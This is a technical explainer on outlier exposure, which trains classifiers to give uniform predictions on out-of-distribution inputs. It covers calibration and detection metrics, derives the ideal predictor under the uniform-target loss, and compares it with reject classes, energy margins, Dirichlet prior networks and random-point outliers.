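# Outlier exposure: training models to give uniform predictions on inputs outside their training data

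## Why classifiers are confident on unfamiliar inputs, and how this is measured

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. In use, they often label inputs that belong to none of their classes with near certainty. Outlier exposure is one remedy. During training, engineers add inputs from outside the classes and penalise the network unless it spreads its probability equally over all classes on those inputs, so that each of ten classes would get 10%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) gave the method its name, though the idea is slightly older.

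An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If the logits for K classes are z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

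$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

If a classifier assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to the classes cat, dog and horse, the softmax converts them to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling all three logits raises the probability of "cat" to 87%, and multiplying the original logits by five raises it above 99%. Scaling the logits this way widens the gaps between them but keeps the classes in the same order.

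These probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so the classifier cannot output "none of these". The closest it can come is to give each class a probability of 1/K, which requires equal logits. Networks seldom do this without being trained to. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential in the formula, which grows so fast that small additions to a logit change the output substantially. Their classifier for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, gave random noise an average top probability of 91%.

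The other half of the explanation is how networks are trained. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the labelled examples. Inputs outside that set do not affect the loss, so two networks can give identical outputs on every training example, and therefore have the same loss, but give opposite answers on a picture of static. A network's output on such an input is a side effect of fitting its weights to the training examples.

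Chance therefore plays a large part. In a comparison reported in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, a 2026 paper on an alternative loss, researchers trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 five times, changing only the random seed. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Some of the five networks gave highly confident labels to pictures of house numbers, which resemble none of the ten classes.

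Training also pushes confidence upwards. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising the correct label's probability from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on that example from 0.105 to 0.010. Training therefore keeps widening the gaps between logits, and nothing in the loss limits this to familiar inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in networks built from ReLU units, a very common component, confidence approaches 100% far from the data in almost every direction.

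Recent networks are also overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and measured the average probability it gave its top label on several kinds of input. The average was 98% on CIFAR-10 test photographs, where about 94% of those labels were correct. It was 84% on house numbers, 86% on photographs of other kinds of object, and 87% on uniform random noise, although none of the ten labels was correct for any of these inputs.

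### Confidence and calibration

In this literature, confidence means the largest class probability that the model gives for an input. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still describes it as the standard measure, but warns that it can be spuriously large for both right and wrong predictions. In the cat, dog and horse example, the confidence is 67%. It is usually much higher for strong networks on familiar data, and *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median above 99.999% on CIFAR-10. The same paper finds that having more classes does not always spread predictions out more. Its strong pretrained network for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet left a smaller median probability for the classes other than the top one than its network for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 did.

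High confidence is harmless if the model is right often enough to deserve it. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure how far a model falls short, Guo and colleagues sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The result is the expected calibration error:

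$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where n is the number of predictions and |B_m| the number in bin m. Suppose a model makes 200 predictions. In one bin are 150 with confidence 0.95, of which 135 are correct, or 90%. In another are 50 with confidence 0.60, of which 25 are correct, or 50%. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, and the calibration error is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 0.06.

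In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were more accurate than the small networks of earlier decades but had larger calibration errors. This pattern no longer holds in general. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer designs, including vision transformers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

So far, the test data has come from the same source as the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a deployed system's probabilities should also be calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and extended the measurement to test sets that include such inputs. If the same model in the example is also tested on 50 OOD inputs and gives each a confidence of 0.95, accuracy in the upper bin drops from 90% to 67.5%, because none of these inputs has a correct label. The calibration error rises from 0.06 to 0.24.

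### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a threshold

Using confidence only to flag unfamiliar inputs is less demanding. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest method, which later work treats as the baseline. It flags an input as OOD if the classifier's confidence falls below a chosen threshold. The threshold needs no particular meaning as a probability, because the method only requires unfamiliar inputs to get lower confidence than familiar ones, and on the whole they do. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried scoring inputs by the distance between the network's output and a uniform distribution, which gave closely related results.

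However, the two groups overlap. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. The model assigns very low uncertainty to some clothing and high uncertainty to some digits, so no threshold separates the two cleanly. A measure of detection has to quantify this overlap. An invented example with 20 familiar and 20 OOD inputs shows how the two usual measures work.

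| Confidence | Familiar inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 9 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random OOD input. The curve plots correct alarms against false alarms as the threshold moves. There are 400 pairs here. Each of the 18 in-distribution inputs at 0.90 outranks 19 OOD inputs, and each of the two at 0.30 outranks nine. That makes 360 pairs, or an AUROC of 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

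FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, measures performance at a single threshold. One picks a group to count as "positive", sets the threshold to catch 95% of that group, and reports the share of the other group caught by mistake. Lower is better. The same model outputs can give different values depending on which group is positive. If the OOD inputs are positive, flagging everything at or below 0.50 catches 19 of the 20, along with two familiar inputs, so FPR95 is 10%. If the familiar inputs are positive, accepting at least 19 of them requires lowering the threshold to 0.30, which also accepts 11 OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 55%. AUROC is 90% in both cases.

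Papers on outlier exposure differ in which inputs they count as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the rate of false alarms on familiar data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, count familiar inputs as positive and report the share of OOD inputs that the detector correctly rejects, where higher is better. Hein and colleagues do not say which they use, but their wording suggests that familiar inputs are positive. Comparing FPR95 figures across these papers without checking which inputs are positive will lead to mistakes.

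### Good detection with bad calibration

A model can detect OOD inputs well and still be poorly calibrated, because detection depends only on how its confidence scores rank the inputs, while calibration depends on the scores' actual values. A model with confidence 0.99 on every familiar input and 0.95 on every OOD input would have an AUROC of 100%, but it would still be 95% confident in labels that are never right. Real networks come close to this. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, a CIFAR-10 network distinguished photographs from Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 97%, yet its average confidence on the noise was 77%.

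Calibration can also improve with almost no gain in detection. The standard way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature, fitted on held-out labelled data. A temperature above one lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so their ranking barely changes, and with only two classes it cannot change at all. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods, reports that temperature scaling raised AUROC from 88.0% to 88.1% for separating CIFAR-10 from similar-looking photographs. Better detection therefore does not establish better calibration, or vice versa, so claims for outlier exposure need checking on both.

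### Near, far and shifted inputs

OOD inputs also differ in how hard they are to recognise. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of a bottle or an apple is near OOD because it shows a single everyday object in the same style as the training photographs, but from a class outside CIFAR-10. A picture of a house number is far OOD because both its content and its basic image statistics are different. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, separates near from far OOD in much the same way.

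In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 threshold detector was, as expected, better at detecting far OOD inputs than near ones, with an AUROC of 91% against 88%. For CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes, the order was reversed, with 78% for far and 80% for near. Ordinary confidence is therefore not a reliable measure of distance from the training data. For the much larger ImageNet, with a thousand classes, it is hard to decide which subjects count as near, so the same benchmark groups the test sets by how difficult they are for detectors. The finding that near OOD is harder on ImageNet therefore comes partly from the definition.

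Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves their correct labels unchanged, as when a photograph of a dog is blurry. In the notation of Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, P(X) changes while P(C|X), the probability of each class given the input, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts covariate shift as one form of OOD, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat such images as in-distribution because their labels still apply. The second usage is more helpful for outlier exposure, because the desired output for the blurry photograph is still "dog", not equal probabilities over ten classes.

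### The order in which the methods appeared

Several groups had tried to lower confidence on anomalous inputs by 2018, so the idea did not come from a single paper. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that neighbouring fields developed much the same idea under other names, such as "background modeling". Three papers set the pattern for later work.

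Lee and colleagues published the first such method in November 2017. They added a penalty to the training loss that pulls predictions on outliers towards the uniform distribution. Since nobody can sample every possible outlier, they trained a second network alongside the classifier to generate images near the edge of the training data.

In December 2018 two groups published simpler alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the generator with existing real data, using web photographs for image classifiers and Wikipedia sentences for text classifiers. They also kept the test outliers out of training and tuning, whereas the earlier paper had tuned its models separately for each kind of test outlier. Hein and colleagues used noise images because they preferred not to assume what real outliers would look like.

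Researchers still use the uniform target, and now mostly debate where the outliers should come from. Tang and colleagues' 2026 method fills half of every training batch with synthetic images that blend features of different training images, and trains the model to give every class equal probability on them.

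## The uniform-target loss and the predictor it produces

Outlier exposure changes only the loss, not the network's architecture or its softmax output. It adds a second cross-entropy term to the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled data. This term compares the network's prediction on each outlier with the uniform distribution. One can derive exactly which prediction minimises the combined loss at each input.

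### The objective

Let p_k(x) be the probability that the network gives to class k on input x, with K classes in all. Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{labelled data}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outlier set}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

The penalty weight λ sets how much the average over outliers counts relative to the average over labelled examples.

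With ten classes, the outlier term is smallest when the network assigns 10% to every class, where it equals log 10, or 2.30. If the network assigns 99% to one class and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other nine, the term rises to 6.12. Almost all of that comes from those nine classes, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

The earlier loss of Lee and colleagues looks different but has the same effect. They penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the uniform distribution U and the prediction:

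$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_k} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k \;-\; \log K$$

This is the cross-entropy minus log K. Since log K is a constant, the two versions have the same gradient and the same minimum.

The gradient is simple too. The softmax formula gives log p_k = z_k − log Σ e^{z_j}, where z_k is the logit of class k, so the loss on one outlier is

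$$\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} z_j$$

and its derivative with respect to z_k is p_k − 1/K. Suppose an outlier gets the logits from the earlier cat, dog and horse example, and so probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The derivatives are 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. Gradient descent moves against them, so it lowers the logit for "cat" and raises the other two, most of all the one for "horse". The pull stops when all three probabilities are equal.

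On a labelled example, the derivative is p_k − 1 for the correct class and p_k for the others. In both cases it is the prediction minus the target. The derivatives sum to zero across the classes, so neither term affects the overall level of the logits. For example, adding 10 to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Two of the alternatives described below use this overall level, which the loss leaves free.

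Random labels produce the same gradient, on average, as the uniform target. Suppose each outlier gets a label drawn at random from the K classes, redrawn every time the outlier comes up, and the network trains with ordinary cross-entropy. The derivative for logit k is p_k − 1 in a fraction 1/K of the draws and p_k in the rest, which averages to p_k − 1/K. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, give the general result: cross-entropy on sampled labels pulls a network towards the distribution that the labels come from. The uniform target does this without the sampling noise. Redrawing the labels matters because a large network could memorise a fixed random label for each outlier and become confident in it.

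### One training step and its settings

In code, outlier exposure adds a few lines to an ordinary training loop:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples and a batch of outliers.
2. Run both batches through the network and apply the softmax.
3. Average −log p_y over the labelled batch.
4. Average −(1/K) Σ log p_k over the outlier batch.
5. Add λ times the second average to the first.
6. Compute the gradient of the total and update the weights.

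*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022), which builds on the code of Hendrycks and colleagues, uses 128 labelled images and 256 outliers per training step. Steps 3 and 4 take averages, so the larger outlier batch does not increase the penalty weight.

Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They mostly took a network they had already trained in the ordinary way and fine-tuned it with outliers, making ten passes through the labelled data for images and two for text. They picked λ early on, using separate validation outliers such as noise and scrambled photographs, and kept it low enough that classification accuracy hardly changed.

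In the CIFAR-10 test, training with outliers from the start worked better than adding them in fine-tuning. A network trained without outliers misclassified 5.16% of test photographs. At a threshold that caught 95% of OOD inputs, it also wrongly flagged 34.9% of familiar photographs. Fine-tuning with outliers cut these false alarms to 9.5%, with a classification error of 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers cut them to 6.2% and lowered the error to 4.26%. The other experiments used fine-tuning because it takes less time and sometimes less memory.

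Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one network at each of five values of λ from 0.1 to 2. They reported FPR95, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. For CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 over six OOD test sets fell from 52% at λ = 0.1 to 36% at 0.5 and 33% at 2. The gain came from inputs far from the training data. Acceptance of smoothed noise fell from 56% to 2%, and of house numbers from 70% to 37%, but acceptance of CIFAR-10 photographs, which look similar to the training data, stayed above 80% throughout.

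For CIFAR-10 the average stayed between 14% and 16% at every setting. With a heavier penalty, the acceptance rate for new photographs from the source of the training outliers dropped from 13% to 2%, while the rate for CIFAR-100 photographs rose from 48% to 56%. The model therefore fitted the outlier set more closely but did no better on near-OOD inputs. Accuracy varied by about a third of a percentage point on either dataset. The recommended default is λ = 1.

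### Deriving the ideal predictor

Suppose that data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough to give any output at any input. Let p_in(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs at x, which measures how common such inputs are there, and p_out(x) the density of the outlier set. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of label y for an in-distribution input at x, and q(y|x) the network's output, the quantity written p_k above. The contribution of the point x to the expected loss is

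$$-\sum_{y=1}^{K}\Bigl[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y|x) + \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Bigr]\log q(y|x)$$

A fully flexible network can minimise this separately at every x. The bracket is a fixed positive weight for each class, and the only constraint is that the outputs add up to one. With a Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, the minimum requires the ratio of weight to output to be the same for every class, so the outputs are proportional to the weights. The weights add up to p_in(x) + λp_out(x), and dividing by this sum gives

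$$q(y|x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y|x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove the same result and write it more compactly. Let r(x) be the probability that an input at x is in-distribution, if λ outliers arrive for every in-distribution input:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}, \qquad q(y|x) = r(x)\,p(y|x) + \frac{1-r(x)}{K}$$

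The ideal output is thus a weighted average of the correct answer for familiar inputs and the uniform distribution.

In an example with two classes, the first class has a true probability of 0.95 at some input. If the two densities are equal there and λ is 0.5, then r is 1/1.5, or two thirds, and the ideal confidence is ⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.80. The table shows how the ideal confidence changes with the relative density of outliers.

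| Outlier density divided by in-distribution density | r(x) | Ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Confidence falls, but the first class remains the most probable in every row. The formula shrinks all the true probabilities by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, so the order of the classes cannot change while r is above zero. In the ideal case, outlier exposure therefore does not reduce accuracy, and the 0.1-point rise in error after fine-tuning is close to this ideal. Real networks have limited data and capacity, and Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that such networks may approach it extremely slowly.

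### What depends on the outlier set

The prediction depends on the two densities only through their ratio, so a network only has to learn whether an image is more typical of the labelled data or of the outlier set. It does not have to learn how common each image is, which is very hard for photographs. What it learns depends heavily on the choice of outliers.

Uniform random noise has the same density everywhere, so when it serves as the outlier data, r(x) rises and falls with p_in(x) alone. Separating photographs from noise is then in theory equivalent to estimating the density of the photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise. It separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 100%, but its average AUROC on seven other kinds of OOD input was 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

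The theory holds only with unlimited samples. Uniform noise could produce any image, but drawing anything like a photograph is so unlikely that it never happens in training. For practical purposes, both densities are zero at a photograph of a classroom or a face, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The loss does not constrain the network there, so the network's output depends on how it extrapolates.

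Natural images can leave the same gap. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with pictures of house numbers as the only outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution photographs, the network accepted only 0.03% of new house numbers. But it accepted an average of 64% of OOD inputs across seven other test sets, little better than a network trained without outliers. House numbers are easy to tell from animals and vehicles, and the features that separate them may not help the network detect other kinds of OOD input.

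Even where training inputs are plentiful, the ideal confidence matches accuracy only for the mixture used in training. In the two-class example, if 100 familiar inputs and 50 randomly labeled outliers fall at the same point, the first class is correct for 95 of the familiar inputs and, by chance, about 25 of the outliers. The total is about 120 out of 150, or 80%, which matches the confidence.

If no outliers appear in use, the network is right 95% of the time at 80% confidence, so it is underconfident. If outliers appear at the training rate and every label it gives them counts as an error, as in the calibration tests described earlier, it is right on 95 of 150 inputs, or 63%, so it is overconfident. Choosing λ therefore amounts to guessing how common outliers will be, but published values are based on detection results and accuracy, not on estimates of outlier frequency.

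### A reject class

The most direct alternative is to add a reject class, an extra output that means "none of the known classes", and to label every outlier with it. The same derivation gives an ideal output of 1 − r(x) for the reject class and r(x)p(y|x) for each ordinary class. In the two-class example, these probabilities are 0.33 for the reject class, 0.63 for the first class and 0.03 for the second. Dividing the 0.33 equally between the two ordinary classes gives 0.80 and 0.20, the same output as under the uniform target.

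That division discards information. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs by country, and the other is common to all. For a photograph of the common side, the correct prediction is equal probability for every country. If the outliers are poker chips, the uniform target is equal probabilities for them too, so even a perfect network gives the same output for a chip as for the common side of a genuine coin. A perfect network with a reject class would give the chip a high reject probability and the coin a low one.

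In practice, though, Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with a reject class were worse at detecting OOD inputs than classifiers trained with the uniform target, but they gave no figures. Bitterwolf and colleagues later compared the two methods by training five networks of each kind with the same architecture, training schedule and outlier set. They scored the reject-class networks both by the reject probability and by the largest probability among the ordinary classes. The table gives FPR95, again as the percentage of OOD inputs accepted.

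| Labelled data | Training and score | Average over OOD test sets | Photographs from the other CIFAR set | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform target, confidence | 15 | 54 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reject class, reject probability | 19 | 73 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reject class, largest ordinary probability | 16 | 55 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform target, confidence | 35 | 83 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Reject class, reject probability | 31 | 94 | 12 |
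| CIFAR-100 | Reject class, largest ordinary probability | 36 | 83 | 40 |

Hendrycks and colleagues' finding holds here for CIFAR-10 when the reject probability is used as the score, but for CIFAR-100 the average goes the other way. The ideal outputs help explain this. The reject probability depends only on r(x), that is, on how much an input resembles the outlier set rather than the labelled data. It works well on house numbers and badly on photographs that look like the labelled ones. The largest ordinary probability is r(x) times the classifier's certainty, so it is also low when the classifier gives several classes similar probabilities. Confidence under the uniform target combines the same two quantities slightly differently and gives nearly identical results.

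Across five combinations of labelled data and outliers, networks trained with the uniform target or either version of the reject class accepted between 19% and 20% of OOD inputs on average, compared with 61% for networks trained in the ordinary way. The choice among these methods therefore matters far less than whether the network trains on suitable outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider the largest probability among the ordinary classes the safest score when the kind of OOD input is unknown.

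They also tested a network with a yes-or-no output for "in-distribution" in addition to the usual class outputs. This network can learn from in-distribution images that have no class label, which the standard uniform-target loss cannot use. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels, a network trained with outlier exposure on that tenth accepted 86% of OOD inputs. The network with the additional output, which also trained on the unlabelled images, accepted 30%.

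### An energy margin

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the overall level of the logits, which the softmax ignores. They define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so energy can separate inputs that confidence does not. In one example, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gives a photograph like those it was trained on a confidence of 1.00 and an energy of −11.2. It gives a photograph of a house number a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.1.

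Their training loss widens this gap. It keeps the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled data and adds, with a weight of 0.1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\bigl[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\bigl[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\bigr]$$

The first part penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above the margin m_in, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below m_out. The best margins for CIFAR-10 were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5.

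Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal energy lies between the two margins, at a position set by the probability that the input is in-distribution. Where the densities are equal, it is halfway, at −14. The energy therefore estimates the same thing as the reject probability. The ideal class probabilities are those of an ordinary classifier, so the confidence in the two-class example stays at 0.95 instead of dropping to 0.80. This avoids lowering confidence on familiar inputs, but it leaves the original problem in place because the loss does not train the network to give low confidence on outliers. Anyone using such a network has to check the energy as well as the class probabilities.

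Experiments comparing the energy margin with the uniform target gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one network with each loss, using the same outliers and settings. FPR95, the share of OOD inputs accepted, fell from 8.5% with the uniform target to 3.3% with the energy margin for CIFAR-10, and from 58% to 48% for CIFAR-100. In the main tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the energy margin did slightly worse than the uniform target, with 19% against 15% for CIFAR-10 and 36% against 35% for CIFAR-100. However, they fine-tuned the energy network for only ten passes through the data, whereas the uniform-target network trained with outliers for all 100 passes. The advantage Liu and colleagues found may hold only for short fine-tuning.

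### Dirichlet prior networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, address the ambiguity in the coin example. A flat prediction can mean that the input is familiar but the classes overlap there, or that the input is unlike the training data. Their network predicts a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter per class, α_k = e^{z_k}. The average prediction for class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters, which is the softmax. The sum, called the precision, measures how tightly the distribution clusters around that average.

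With two classes, parameters of (50, 50) mean that the probabilities are almost certainly close to fifty-fifty. Parameters of (1, 1), the target for outliers, mean that every split is equally likely. The softmax output is 50% for each class in both cases, and only the precision differs, at 100 and 2 respectively. The logarithm of the precision equals the negative of Liu and colleagues' energy, so both methods store the extra information in the overall level of the logits.

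For labelled examples, the target is a distribution concentrated sharply on the correct class. In their 2019 paper, Malinin and Gales identified a flaw in how the original 2018 loss handles overlapping classes. Suppose that identical inputs carry the first label half the time and the second label the other half, with targets of (101, 1) and (1, 101). The loss trains the network to cover both targets with a single Dirichlet distribution, which must spread out to do so. This lowers its precision, so the output for these inputs looks like the output for an outlier.

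Swapping the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence solves the problem. The loss then averages the targets' parameters, giving (51, 51), which is sharp and centred as intended. Without extra loss terms, the original version misclassified 14.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network and 7.5% for the corrected version.

### Changing the target itself

One can also keep the cross-entropy loss and replace 1/K with another target t_y. The same derivation then gives r(x)p(y|x) + (1 − r(x))t_y as the ideal output.

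Soft labels suit corrupted images better than the uniform target, which discards information still present in the image. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using validation outliers that included familiar photographs with speckle noise or inverted colours, and a person could often still name the object in them. A soft label mixes the original label with the uniform distribution, in proportions that depend on the damage. With ten classes and an even mixture, the original class gets 55% and each of the others 5%. The gradient is still the prediction minus the target, so training lowers confidence only as far as 55%. However, someone has to decide how much certainty should remain for each kind and degree of corruption.

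When some classes are much more common than others, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the class frequencies as the target, though they found that 1/K worked well enough on their own datasets. For example, if a classifier sorts payments into legitimate and fraudulent, and 99% of the labelled examples are legitimate, a uniform target would train it to give an unfamiliar payment a 50% chance of fraud. Using the class frequencies gives 1%, which is a better estimate if the payment does belong to one of the two classes and nothing else is known about it. But the classifier is then 99% confident that the outlier is legitimate, so a detector that flags low confidence will miss it. The detector would have to measure how far the prediction is from the class frequencies instead.

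## Random points: sampling range, number and input dimension

Random points are the easiest outliers to produce. They require no second dataset or generator, only a sampling range (the region of input space from which to draw them) and a number of points to draw. With two input dimensions, one can see the effects of these choices by plotting a network's confidence across the input space, but the same choices have very different effects with more dimensions.

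### Two experiments in the plane

Lee and colleagues drew two classes of points from two round Gaussian distributions and took the square [−50, 50]² as the entire input space. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units to classify the points and to give uniform predictions on 100 outliers. When the outliers came from the whole square, the network remained overconfident in regions close to the two classes. When they came from the smaller square [−20, 20]², it was confident only where the labelled data lay. It gave the classes equal probability across the rest of the larger square, including the parts where it had seen no outliers.

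The model is overconfident near the data because the outliers are too sparse. The large square has one outlier per 100 square units, so the nearest one to a random location is about 5 units away on average. The small square has one per 16 square units, which reduces that distance to about 2. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 1, so that nearly all its points lie within 3 units of its centre. Confidence should fall somewhere in the ring between 3 and 6 units from the centre. With the large square, that ring contains fewer than one outlier on average and is empty about 43% of the time. With the small square, it contains about five on average.

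Lee and colleagues expected more points from the large square to solve the problem, but noted that covering the space of real inputs might take an almost infinite number of points. They concluded that outliers near the data are more effective, and suggested that the effect of these outliers might spread from the edge of the data to the rest of the space.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether it does. They centred two classes with a standard deviation of 1 at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), used a similar network, and counted everything more than three standard deviations from both centres as OOD. They first placed the training outliers only at the edges of the classes and tested on points from all of [−50, 50]². The network trained with the uniform target was highly confident at many points far from the data,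 while one trained on the same outliers with a reject class assigned the far points to that class. When they instead drew the training outliers from all of [−50, 50]² except the regions occupied by the classes, both networks separated familiar from OOD points. They do not report how many outliers they drew, but the result is what Lee and colleagues expected from a large enough number.

Both papers used outliers near the data, but only one found that low confidence spread outwards. This difference is probably due to how far the outliers reached from the data. If the classes are placed where Vernekar and colleagues put them, the square [−20, 20]² extends 7 units beyond the outer edge of each class and 17 units above and below it, whereas the edge outliers occupy only a narrow band.

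Sampling outliers from a narrow band determines the logits at one distance from the data but hardly constrains their slope. Suppose the two logits are equal in the middle of a band 1 unit wide, and their difference grows by 0.1 per unit further out. Inside the band the difference stays within 0.05, so confidence is at most 51% and the loss is near its minimum. If the trend continues for another 45 units, the difference reaches 4.5 and confidence reaches 99%. Spreading the outliers over 15 units would correct this, because the loss would penalise the 82% confidence at the far end, where the difference would be 1.5.

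With a reject class, the target at the edge of the data is a single class rather than a tie. Training has to raise the reject logit above the others on the way out from the data, and the network may continue that trend further out. Vernekar and colleagues offer this as an intuition and say they cannot guarantee it. Lee and colleagues did not find this advantage when they compared the two methods on photographs, using a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as outliers. On unfamiliar photographs from Tiny ImageNet, AUROC was 32% with the uniform target and 5% with a reject class, so both networks did worse than guessing. Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the outliers in that comparison did not follow the edge of the data well, which is certainly true of house numbers.

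The two-dimensional experiments suggest that outliers should be dense near the data and extend as far as the inputs the network will meet. They don't support a more precise rule, because both papers show the results as plots without error rates. Lee and colleagues' small square shows that low confidence can extend well past the last outlier, but the edge outliers show that this doesn't always happen. Vernekar and colleagues report similar results with other numbers of hidden units and input dimensions, but give no figures. With sigmoid units, whose output is bounded, fewer distant points received high confidence.

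Work on regression, in which a network predicts a number and its own uncertainty about it, also supports the idea that the effect of outliers near the data can spread further out. Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, found in a simple example that a network trained without outliers gave an arbitrary level of uncertainty away from the data. When trained with outliers close to the data, it reached the intended level further out as well. They concluded that the outliers need not cover the whole input space. Given the results for classifiers, it would be safer to check this for each type of network, over the full range of inputs it may receive.

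### The cost of a wider range

Widening the sampling range from [−20, 20]^d to [−50, 50]^d, where d is the number of input dimensions, makes each side 2.5 times longer and the volume 2.5^d times larger, so keeping the same density of outliers takes 2.5^d times as many points. That is about 6 times as many in two dimensions (625 instead of 100) and about 9,500 times as many in ten.

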